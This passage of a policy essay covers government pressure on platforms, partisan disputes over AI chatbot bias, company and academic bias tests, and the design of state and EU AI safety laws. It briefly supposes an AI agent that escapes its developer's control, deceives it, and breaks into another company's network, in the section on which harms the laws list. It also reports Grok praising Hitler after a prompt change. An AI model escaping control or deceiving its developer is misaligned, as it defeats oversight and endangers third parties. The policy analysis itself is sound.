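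Two weeks later, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, at the Justice Department's demand. Officials argued that such apps endangered agents. They said a gunman who attacked an immigration office in Dallas that September had searched for apps that tracked agents. Apple told the developer the app could be used to harm officers. Google removed similar apps, and Meta took down a Chicago group with tens of thousands of members after hearing from the department.

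The danger may have been real, but the law generally lets people share where they have seen police in public. Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app that stored videos of immigration agents and was much less useful for finding them. ICEBlock's developer sued in December 2025, arguing that the government had coerced Apple.

| Official and company | Power over the company | What the official conveyed | What followed |
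| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York regulator and Lloyd's, 2018 (as alleged) | Could fine it | Leniency if it dropped gun groups | It dropped the NRA |
| FBI and Twitter, 2020 | Could investigate crimes | Lists of accounts to check | Platforms acted on about half of the FBI's reports |
| White House and Facebook, 2021 | Could propose changes to antitrust law and Section 230 | Angry demands and hints about "options" | Facebook removed or demoted some posts and refused other requests |
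| FCC chairman and ABC, 2025 | Licensed its stations | "The easy way or the hard way" | ABC suspended Kimmel that day |
| Justice Department and Apple, 2025 | Was already suing it over antitrust | A demand to remove ICEBlock | Apple removed it that day |

A company's quick response is evidence of coercion but does not prove it. Apple may have agreed that the app was dangerous, just as Facebook may have agreed that some vaccine claims were. In both cases, officials spoke of safety, and the company had a lot of money at stake in dealings with the government unrelated to the speech. The Federal Trade Commission's demands on advertisers and their critics raised a similar concern.

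### The dispute with Europe

The administration and its allies in Congress have accused European officials of jawboning as well. In July 2025, the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published a report calling the EU's Digital Services Act a threat to Americans' speech. Their case had three main parts:

1. Large platforms prefer to have one set of rules for the whole world, so a rule they adopt to satisfy Brussels also applies to Americans.
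2. Officials treat ordinary political speech as harmful. At a European Commission workshop in May 2025, the material for one exercise classed "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.
3. The Act's codes of conduct are voluntary only in name, since a platform that refuses to sign one may face closer scrutiny and fines of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

The Commission answered that the Act applies only in the EU and that other European and national laws, not the Act, define illegal content. It added that platforms make more than 99% of their removal decisions on their own initiative under their own terms. This figure does not rebut the committee's first point, because if a platform rewrites its terms to please a regulator, every removal under those terms will still count as the platform's own decision.

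The committee's evidence has gaps too. A workshop exercise is not an order to remove a real post. The committee obtained its documents by subpoena and chose which to publish, a weakness shared with the Twitter Files. A company can also follow a European rule only in Europe, as several do with content that is illegal in one country. Stronger evidence that the Act censors Americans would be a rule that a platform changed worldwide because of the Act, along with posts by Americans that the platform then removed under that rule.

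Thierry Breton did give the critics a good example. In August 2024, as the European commissioner responsible for the Act, he wrote to Musk hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X. He reminded Musk of X's duties and mentioned the possible spread of harmful content. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, and Breton resigned the next month. An official with power over a company had warned it about an interview with an American presidential candidate, which is close to what Carr later did to ABC.

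The €120 million fine on X in December 2025 is a weaker example of censorship. The European Commission penalized X for selling blue check marks that misled users about who had been verified, for keeping an inadequate record of its advertisements, and for obstructing researchers. None of these findings required X to delete a post. The Commission continued a separate investigation into how X handled illegal content. Secretary of State Marco Rubio nevertheless called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people.

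Later that month the State Department barred Breton and four campaigners and researchers from the United States. Two ran HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse, and a third ran the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers. The fourth was Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate and a legal permanent resident of the United States. A federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

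Rubio accused the five of leading efforts to coerce American platforms. That is at least arguable for Breton, who had held regulatory power. The other four could publish reports and urge companies or governments to act, but they could not fine anyone. The administration used government power to punish them for their speech, the same wrong it accused Biden's officials of committing.

### Whether moderation follows the party in power

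On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and replace them with notes written by users. Meta would also drop some restrictions on posts about immigration and gender, and its software would scan mainly for serious violations such as terrorism and fraud. He said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that the election felt like a cultural turning point. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump said, "Probably."

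Meta had other reasons to want Trump's goodwill. The Federal Trade Commission was about to take it to trial to try to separate it from Instagram and WhatsApp. Later in January, Meta paid $25 million to settle a lawsuit over its suspension of Trump in 2021. X Corp. (2026) confirmed to members of Congress that it had paid $10 million in a similar settlement with Trump and others, although a judge had dismissed their case and X's lawyers had argued against reviving it. YouTube paid $24.5 million. These companies had generally won such cases before Trump returned to office, so a weak legal position is not a convincing explanation for the payments.

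The dates partly fit the idea that platforms try to please whoever governs. Twitter indulged Trump while he was president, Facebook worried about Biden's White House in 2021, and Meta relaxed its rules as Trump returned to office. But several platforms also relaxed their rules under Biden. Musk's Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy in November 2022. Meta let Trump back in early 2023, and that June YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election. Changes of owner, the end of the pandemic emergency and the cost of moderation probably explain some of this.

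Trust and safety professionals described several of these pressures at once in interviews for *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), by Rachel Moran and colleagues at the University of Washington. The interviews covered layoffs between 2021 and 2023 and growing political hostility to the field. One of the researchers, Kate Starbird, had faced a congressional investigation and a lawsuit over her work on election rumours, which gave her unusual knowledge of the subject and a personal stake in it.

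Interviews like these can show what moderators feared and which projects they abandoned. They are less useful for telling political motives from financial ones, because an employee who loses her job rarely sees how executives weighed the two. Technology companies were also laying off people in many departments at the time. The study was also done before Meta's announcement. A future Democratic administration would provide a better test, especially if Meta tightened its rules again without a new owner, a new emergency or new evidence of harm.

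## How the dispute over political bias has moved to AI models

In early 2025, Republicans who had accused social media platforms of censorship began accusing AI companies of it too. In March, Jim Jordan, whose House committee had obtained Facebook's emails about COVID-19 posts, asked 16 companies for records of contact with the Biden administration about suppressing content. MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) names recipients including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Salesforce, but not xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, was then working for President Trump.

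A year later Jordan wrote to ten companies, this time including xAI, to remind them that his subpoenas also covered their communications with European governments (House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026)). His letters show only what he suspected. To confirm his suspicion, the committee would need a document in which an official asks a developer to change a model's answers, and evidence that the developer then changed them.

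### State officials and chatbot answers

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, complained that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had ranked Trump last when asked to order the five most recent presidents by their record on antisemitism. He demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, and suggested that their chatbots might be breaking the state's consumer protection law, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. He also said the companies might lose a federal legal protection.

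One prompt is poor evidence of bias. A ranking of presidents is largely a matter of opinion, and a chatbot may answer differently if asked again. Bailey also offered no comparison, such as a question on which one would expect a Democrat to come last.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* points out that Bailey's complaint was the opposite of Jordan's. Jordan suspected that officials had made companies restrict their models, while Bailey in effect wanted a company to restrict what its model said about Trump. Bailey's office had also led the lawsuit against Biden's officials for pressing platforms over speech, and was now threatening companies with legal consequences over speech about a politician.

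State officials have other reasons to want chatbots restricted. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO* that several states sent OpenAI a subpoena in June 2026 about the safety of its users. Critics said ChatGPT had encouraged people who were thinking of suicide. To answer that criticism, a developer has to decide what its model should refuse to say.

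### The order on "woke AI"

In the same month as Bailey's letters, Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that the federal government buys. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models." The order gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Google's Gemini had done this in February 2024, because Google had trained it to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. Google apologized and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for several months.

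Under the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models that developers built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must give truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them.

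The order's idea of neutrality is slanted, because it names only one side's dogma. Its list of objectionable concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers also study empirically. For example, experiments have found that American employers respond more often to job applications with white-sounding names than to otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. A model that reports this would follow the first principle, but an official might think it violates the second.

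The requirements are milder in practice. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order and repeats the second principle without the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, a vendor must supply its usage policy, a summary of how the model works or was built, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and the kinds of output that safety filters block. Large developers already published much of the basic material, so the order probably added little work for them. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared the guidance to how the government would treat any high-risk contract.

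An agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation, and can charge the vendor for removing the model. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made the rules mandatory in the department's purchasing.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many other agencies, went further in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have let the government test a model for bias at any time without disclosing its methods, and then suspend its use, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). A secret test could easily be used selectively for political reasons. If an official ran 1,000 prompts and reported only the 20 worst answers, almost any model would look biased, and the vendor could not show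 otherwise. A new draft in June required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's usage policy

The first GSA draft also required AI companies to let the government use their systems for any "lawful Government purpose". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects this wording to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

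The department had told Anthropic to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its usage policy's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that federal agencies were ordered to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for protected speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation based on a different law.

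The Pentagon is free to buy from a company with fewer restrictions. The designation is harder to defend, because Anthropic had been open about its restrictions and the designation also puts pressure on other companies that do business with the Pentagon. Trump used the language of political bias to describe the dispute, although it had nothing to do with whether Claude's answers favoured Democrats. A safety policy can therefore become a partisan issue even when it doesn't concern partisan politics.

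### From government purchases to everyone's chatbot

The 2025 order said that the federal government should be reluctant to regulate how AI models work when private customers use them. Less than a year later, on July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy that would come close to regulating this. The FTC argues that people expect AI systems to aim for accuracy, so a company deceives them if it distorts answers to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives".

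The proposal singles out Colorado's AI Act, which makes companies responsible for some discriminatory outcomes. A company that steers its model to comply with such a law may still be deceiving consumers, according to the text quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Rozen and Godoy reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026) that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could therefore create legal risk.

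This theory is partly sound, since customers would have a fair complaint if a company advertised a neutral chatbot and secretly told it to praise one party. But Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object in their *Comments* (2026) that no unaltered, neutral model exists for the FTC to use as a baseline. A model that has only learned to predict text is not much use as an assistant, so developers train it further, often by asking people which of two answers they prefer. This training requires choices about what a good answer is.

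The three groups accept that the government may be able to set such terms for models it buys, but say the First Amendment bars it from imposing them on everyone. They add that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

The groups go too far when they call accuracy an incoherent standard for a language model as a whole. Suppose researchers write 100 factual questions whose true answers embarrass one party and 100 whose true answers embarrass the other. If a model gets 5 of the first set wrong and 25 of the second, it has a measurable political slant. Their objection is much stronger for questions without an agreed answer, which include most of the questions people argue about.

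### What companies promise and how they test it

AI companies have publicly promised neutrality. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted to remove the bias. In October, OpenAI wrote that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". In November, Anthropic published a test of political bias in its own models and its competitors'.

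Meta's evidence was mostly about refusals. The company reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and that it rarely refused one side's request while answering the other's. Refusals are easy to count, but a model that never refuses can still write a persuasive essay for one party and a weak one for the other.

Anthropic tested for political bias with paired prompts. For example, a researcher might ask a model to argue that the Democrats have the better health policy, and separately that the Republicans do. A grader then compares the two answers for depth, quality of argument and willingness to help. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader.

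| Model | Pairs with even-handed answers |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Llama 4 did badly here although its refusal figures had looked good, so a company can choose the measure that makes its model look best. The differences among the top four models are too small to mean much. Human graders agreed with one another on only about 85% of pairs. GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude on 92%, which suggests that Claude did not simply favour Anthropic, its developer. But two models trained on similar text could share a slant.

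Paired prompts work poorly for subjects without two comparable sides. A request for the best case against vaccination doesn't deserve the same treatment as a request for the best case for it, at least if the user wants medical advice. Paired prompts could also miss bias in a model that writes equally good speeches for both parties but gives only one side's explanation when someone asks why rents are rising.

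OpenAI tested a wider range of questions, using about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It graded the answers for faults such as expressing a personal political opinion or covering only one side. By this measure, GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models. Strongly worded liberal prompts affected its objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones.

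OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most people ask about other things. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### What outside researchers found

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions, producing some 180,000 ratings. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant overall, though Republicans saw more of it. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

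Because both parties agree, this result is hard to dismiss as a conservative grievance. But the ratings measure how slanted an answer sounds, and a correct answer can sound slanted if the facts favour one side. A company that trained its models only to improve these ratings might teach them to sound unsure about well-established facts.

People mostly use AI models for tasks other than asking for their political opinions, so Paul Röttger and colleagues tested them with everyday requests, such as one for a blog post. Their 2025 test, IssueBench, combined these requests with 212 political issues to make 2.49 million prompts. The ten models they tested had similar leanings. On a subset of issues where the researchers compared them with American opinion, the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. This is good evidence of a default lean, but it doesn't show whether anyone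 intended it. The lean could come from the training text, the people who rated answers, or a deliberate policy.

Comparing a model before and after a change gives better evidence of intent. Musk had publicly complained that Grok was too liberal. In July 2025 xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction and apologized. The New York Times put the same political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that its answers to more than half had moved to the right by that month. An owner can therefore shift a model in either direction, quickly and for every user.

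All of the models in these tests are now out of date, and repeating the tests with current models could not establish a perfectly neutral standard. Having a representative group of people rate answers during training would not provide one either. In a 2026 paper quoted by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, David Rozado and Philip Tetlock wrote that the model would probably still reproduce "the prevailing norms, assumptions, and biases of that society".

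### How far the comparison with social media holds

Rules about hate speech or election claims can be slanted or unevenly enforced in chatbots, just as they can on social media platforms. But uneven enforcement is much easier to detect in a chatbot, because anyone can send it two requests that differ only in the party they mention.

Other AI safety rules have much less in common with moderation. They concern what a model can help people do, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a hospital's computers, or whether the model might escape its developer's control.

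| | Rules on what a model says | Rules on dangerous capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the parties disagree about what is harmful? | Often | Much less |
| Who can test the model? | Anyone who can use it | Mainly its developer and a few outside specialists |
| How many cases are there to compare? | Millions of answers | A handful of models |
| Who might suffer from political selectivity? | Users on one side | A developer that the government dislikes |

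The claim that safety categories serve a political side is weaker for a test of whether a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, because what the test measures doesn't depend on party. People can still disagree about how likely the danger is and how much to spend on preventing it, but a filter that blocks the instructions treats both parties' supporters alike.

The evidence is also weaker, because the worst of these harms have not happened, and nobody can compare rates of AI-assisted pandemics with and without a rule. Developers run many of the tests themselves and have good reason to keep some details secret, because a full description of a dangerous result could help an attacker. But they may also want to hide a worrying result. Laffont and Tirole's work is probably a better guide to that problem than the history of content moderation.

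Statistics can't do much to show whether a regulator is singling out certain developers either. The *Nature* study compared 9,000 Twitter users, but a regulator might review only six models. If it blocks one, the developer may have been out of favour or its model may have been the most dangerous. Outsiders would need the test results and the regulator's reasons to tell which.

### Whether a safety agency would start to police speech

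The best argument against relying on this distinction is that a body created to prevent cyberattacks or bioweapons may later turn to speech. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies bound by the *Missouri v. Biden* settlement, did something like this:

1. In January 2017 the government classified election systems as critical infrastructure.
2. In 2018 Congress created the agency to protect such infrastructure, mainly from hackers and physical attacks.
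3. False claims about when or how to vote can also disrupt an election, so in 2020 the agency forwarded reports of them from state and local officials to the platforms.

An agency that mainly protected computers had become involved in decisions about social media posts. Each step was understandable, and the agency had stopped forwarding reports by mid-2022.

The US government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models. In March 2025 Wired reported that new terms for the institute's outside partners had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and added a request for work on "reducing ideological bias". The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In September the center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for security weaknesses and for how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. The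 same office now tests models for both security weaknesses and political content, although a government has good reason to study foreign propaganda.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for the most capable AI models lists "harmful manipulation" as a serious risk alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That could mean a model that manipulates millions of voters, which would be a grave harm, but officials would have to decide how to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

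This kind of drift is avoidable. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

A regulator could also influence speech without any change to its official duties. If an official mentions during a safety review that a company's chatbot has been unfair to the president, the company may change the chatbot's answers without being ordered to. Such a hint would be more effective if the regulator could block models. But the government can already use contracts, export controls and consumer law to threaten developers, so most of that danger would remain without a safety regulator.

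## How AI rules can be designed against capture and political misuse

An AI safety law can fail by shutting out small companies, by being too weak to protect anyone, or by letting officials use it against their political opponents. Moss and Carpenter think agencies already have defences that limit the worst capture, such as court review and independent scientific staff. Recent AI laws include only some of these defences, and a defence against one kind of failure can make another more likely.

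### Four laws compared

The final texts of the three American state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They share much of their wording, and each requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents.

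| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
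| Who checks | The developer | The developer, which reports to a new state office | An outside auditor, yearly | The developer; the European Commission can also test models |
| Who pays the checker | No outside checker | Large developers share the office's costs | The developer pays the auditor it chose | The EU pays for the Commission's work |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No fixed number of days |
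| What speech it touches | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction | Same as California | Same as California | Possibly manipulation too |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The California law is the mildest. An analysis for the California State Assembly said it took "a very light-touch approach" and was much narrower than SB 1047. Advocates wanted outside audits in California and New York too, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only Illinois adopted them.

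The American and European fines differ more than the duties they enforce. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the American fine of $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the European fine of 3% is $300 million. If reporting a bad test result would cost that developer $200 million in sales, the European fine could lead it to report the result, but the American one would hardly matter unless the company also feared for its reputation.

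### Which harms to list

A narrow list of harms is the simplest protection against political misuse. All three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident where a model

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision, or
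- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. An official would struggle to use the definition against a chatbot that ranked the president last or gave unwelcome answers about vaccines.

But the list leaves gaps. An attack on a hospital seems to fall outside it if a hacker directs the model step by step, because a human is supervising. The requirement to report critical incidents within 72 hours has gaps too. If a spy steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the theft counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. An agent that escapes and breaks into another company's network without hurting anyone would usually not count either, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

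The EU's AI Act uses a wider definition, which covers systemic risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Officials can therefore respond to dangers that legislators didn't foresee, but an official could also argue that a chatbot's political answers endanger society.

New York's law is a reasonable compromise. It lets a new office write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, but keeps the list of harms in the statute. The office can ask better questions about bioweapons as the science changes, but it can't add misinformation to the list. The arrangement is untested because the law takes effect in January 2027.

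### Which companies to cover

Size thresholds are the main protection against entry-barrier capture. The state laws count the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a developer can't get under the threshold by splitting into smaller companies. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue still have a few duties, such as reporting incidents, but don't need a safety framework.

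The threshold for computing power is less reliable. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) estimates that algorithms improve by about 400% a year, so the same result takes a fifth of the computing power a year later. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model while staying far below the American threshold.

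Ball worries more about the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small companies as everyone trains larger models. He also points out that thresholds based on computing power missed some of the first "reasoning" models, although these were plainly at the frontier. He proposes regulating the leading companies, including what they do internally, rather than individual models. Companies are easier to identify than models, but a small developer with a cheap and dangerous model would still escape regulation.

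Someone therefore has to update the thresholds. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, and can also designate a model that falls below it. This is faster than waiting for a legislature, but it lets officials choose which models to target. Published criteria and a right to appeal would reduce the risk of misuse.

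### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The rules included strong safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and the price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

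Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system on a random half of 473 factories:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. An independent agency made surprise visits to repeat some of the measurements, and auditors knew that any reading had a 20% chance of a repeat.
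4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings had been.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit. The new system cut this to about 6%. The factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones improved the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

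Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes together, so we don't know how well random assignment would work without surprise visits. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI safety, because a second agency can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney.

Illinois's audits look more like the old Gujarat system than the new one. The developer chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor will still want the developer's business next year, as with Anthropic's leaked draft. The developer can also make the auditor work on site and forbid copying or note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets and security but make it harder to check the auditor's work later.

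Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. It could also charge them for audits and assign the auditors by lot from a pool of qualified firms. If six developers each needed a $2 million audit, the state would collect $12 million. Drawing lots would keep an official from choosing a hostile auditor for a company the governor disliked. However, a developer might get an auditor who knows less about its systems, and few firms may be qualified at first.

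OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support for auditing would be more convincing if they also accepted auditors they did not choose.

### What audits of social media platforms missed

Europe has already tried yearly audits of platforms under the Digital Services Act. The platforms hire the auditors themselves, and *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) names KPMG, EY and Deloitte among them. If the auditor finds a failure, the platform has to correct it.

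*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule forbids platforms from using profiles to target ads at users they are reasonably certain are under 18. In its audits of Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted users' stated ages as sufficient, although children often lie about their age. In its audit of YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated how the platform separated minors from adults, but it published no method or error rate.

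Another rule concerns users' control over what a platform recommends. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, admitted that it could not gather enough evidence about the platform's changing software over the whole period. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG had admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. An auditor who wants to keep a client could learn from this to test less or write more vaguely.

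Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe better tests. These were also the first audits under the law, so later ones may be better.

The state AI laws could similarly reward vagueness. They punish a developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a developer that promises to run 40 specific tests takes a greater legal risk than one that promises to test appropriately. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its framework, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for the framework. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a minimum list of tests.

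Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors test how a platform behaves. An auditor could create accounts with a stated age of 19, use them to watch what a typical 13-year-old watches, and record the ads that appear. An AI auditor should likewise run its own tests and not just read the developer's results. Sekwenz and colleagues add that a sample of posts taken before moderation gives different information from one taken afterwards. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model without its safety filters to learn what it can do, and with them to learn how well they work.

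### Technical staff in government

Governments need staff who can understand the audits. Moss and Carpenter describe an argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that regulators in a complicated field may favour an industry without being corrupt, because they depend on it for information. Stricter ethics rules won't solve this problem, because an honest official may still be unable to interpret a test result. McCarty suggests giving regulators training and careers that depend less on the industry.

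Some evidence suggests that expertise helps agencies resist capture. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose research Moss and Carpenter also summarize, found that the US Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control had gained some independence from the industries they regulate, partly by building their own scientific expertise. The federal firearms agency had much less independence from gun dealers. These agencies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much expertise contributed.

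The state AI laws do little to build such expertise. Developers report to emergency management offices in California and Illinois and to the financial regulator in New York, and none of these offices has a duty to test models. Even a small team could deter developers from exaggerating their safety results by repeating a random fifth of each developer's tests, an approach modeled on the surprise visits in Gujarat. Developers would not know in advance which results would be checked.

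AI specialists are expensive, and many of those a regulator hired would come from the companies it regulates and might hope to return. Even those with no such plans may share their former colleagues' view of the world, which James Kwak calls "cultural capture". He suggests bringing in academic advisers and appointing a devil's advocate in the agency to argue against the prevailing view.

Economists disagree about whether to divide the work among several regulators. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that separate regulators are harder to capture, because each has only part of the information and a company must win over more people. But if the problem is a lack of expertise, McCarty's argument implies that spreading the experts across more agencies could make it worse. One federal testing centre that shared its results with the states would keep the specialists together while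 leaving several authorities free to act.

### A public advocate

A public advocate would speak for future competitors and the general public while an agency writes its rules. The advocate needs the right to see drafts, get written answers to objections and, ideally, go to court.

Such advocates already exist, mostly in state agencies, where they represent people who pay electricity and other utility bills. Stein notes in *Perilous Proxies* that several federal advocates from the 1970s did not last long, while the states still use theirs. In Moss and Carpenter's collection, Daniel Schwarcz found that consumer representatives work best when they share a purpose and have both expertise and public legitimacy.

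The need for a shared purpose is hard to meet in AI. Electricity customers mostly want lower bills, but some AI users want cheaper models that refuse less, and others want more protection. A single advocate would have to choose between them, and might well choose whatever the appointing governor wanted. Two advocates with narrow jobs may work better. One would oppose rules that burden newcomers without a good safety reason, and the other would oppose rules too weak to protect the public. They would sometimes disagree, which should help the agency see the tradeoffs it is making.

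### What outsiders can see

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and Illinois also exempts unredacted audits and the auditors' notes. The states have a good reason, since a detailed report could help an attacker, but secrecy also limits press coverage, which Moss and Carpenter consider an important defence against capture. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste despite fierce opposition from the chemical industry, after press reports about Love Canal, a New York neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump. The states will publish yearly summaries of AI incidents without naming companies, so readers won't know whether six incidents involved six developers or one.

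The Digital Services Act partly solves a similar problem by letting approved researchers request platforms' private data. They apply to a national regulator, so the platform doesn't choose who studies it. Europe's fine on X for obstructing researchers suggests a legal right may need strong enforcement.

Outside tests can catch false information that an auditor might accept from a company. Solarova and colleagues cite researchers who set up TikTok accounts that never commented on anything. TikTok still gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for showing 34% of the videos these accounts saw. An auditor who relied on such explanations to check TikTok's software would have been misled.

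None of the three state laws gives outside researchers a right to test AI models. A good law granting that right would stop developers from closing a researcher's account over an embarrassing result, and would reserve the most dangerous tests for people with a security clearance. It would also require the regulator to publish its reasons for approving or refusing researchers, because the regulator could otherwise approve only those who agreed with it.

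### A record of private contacts

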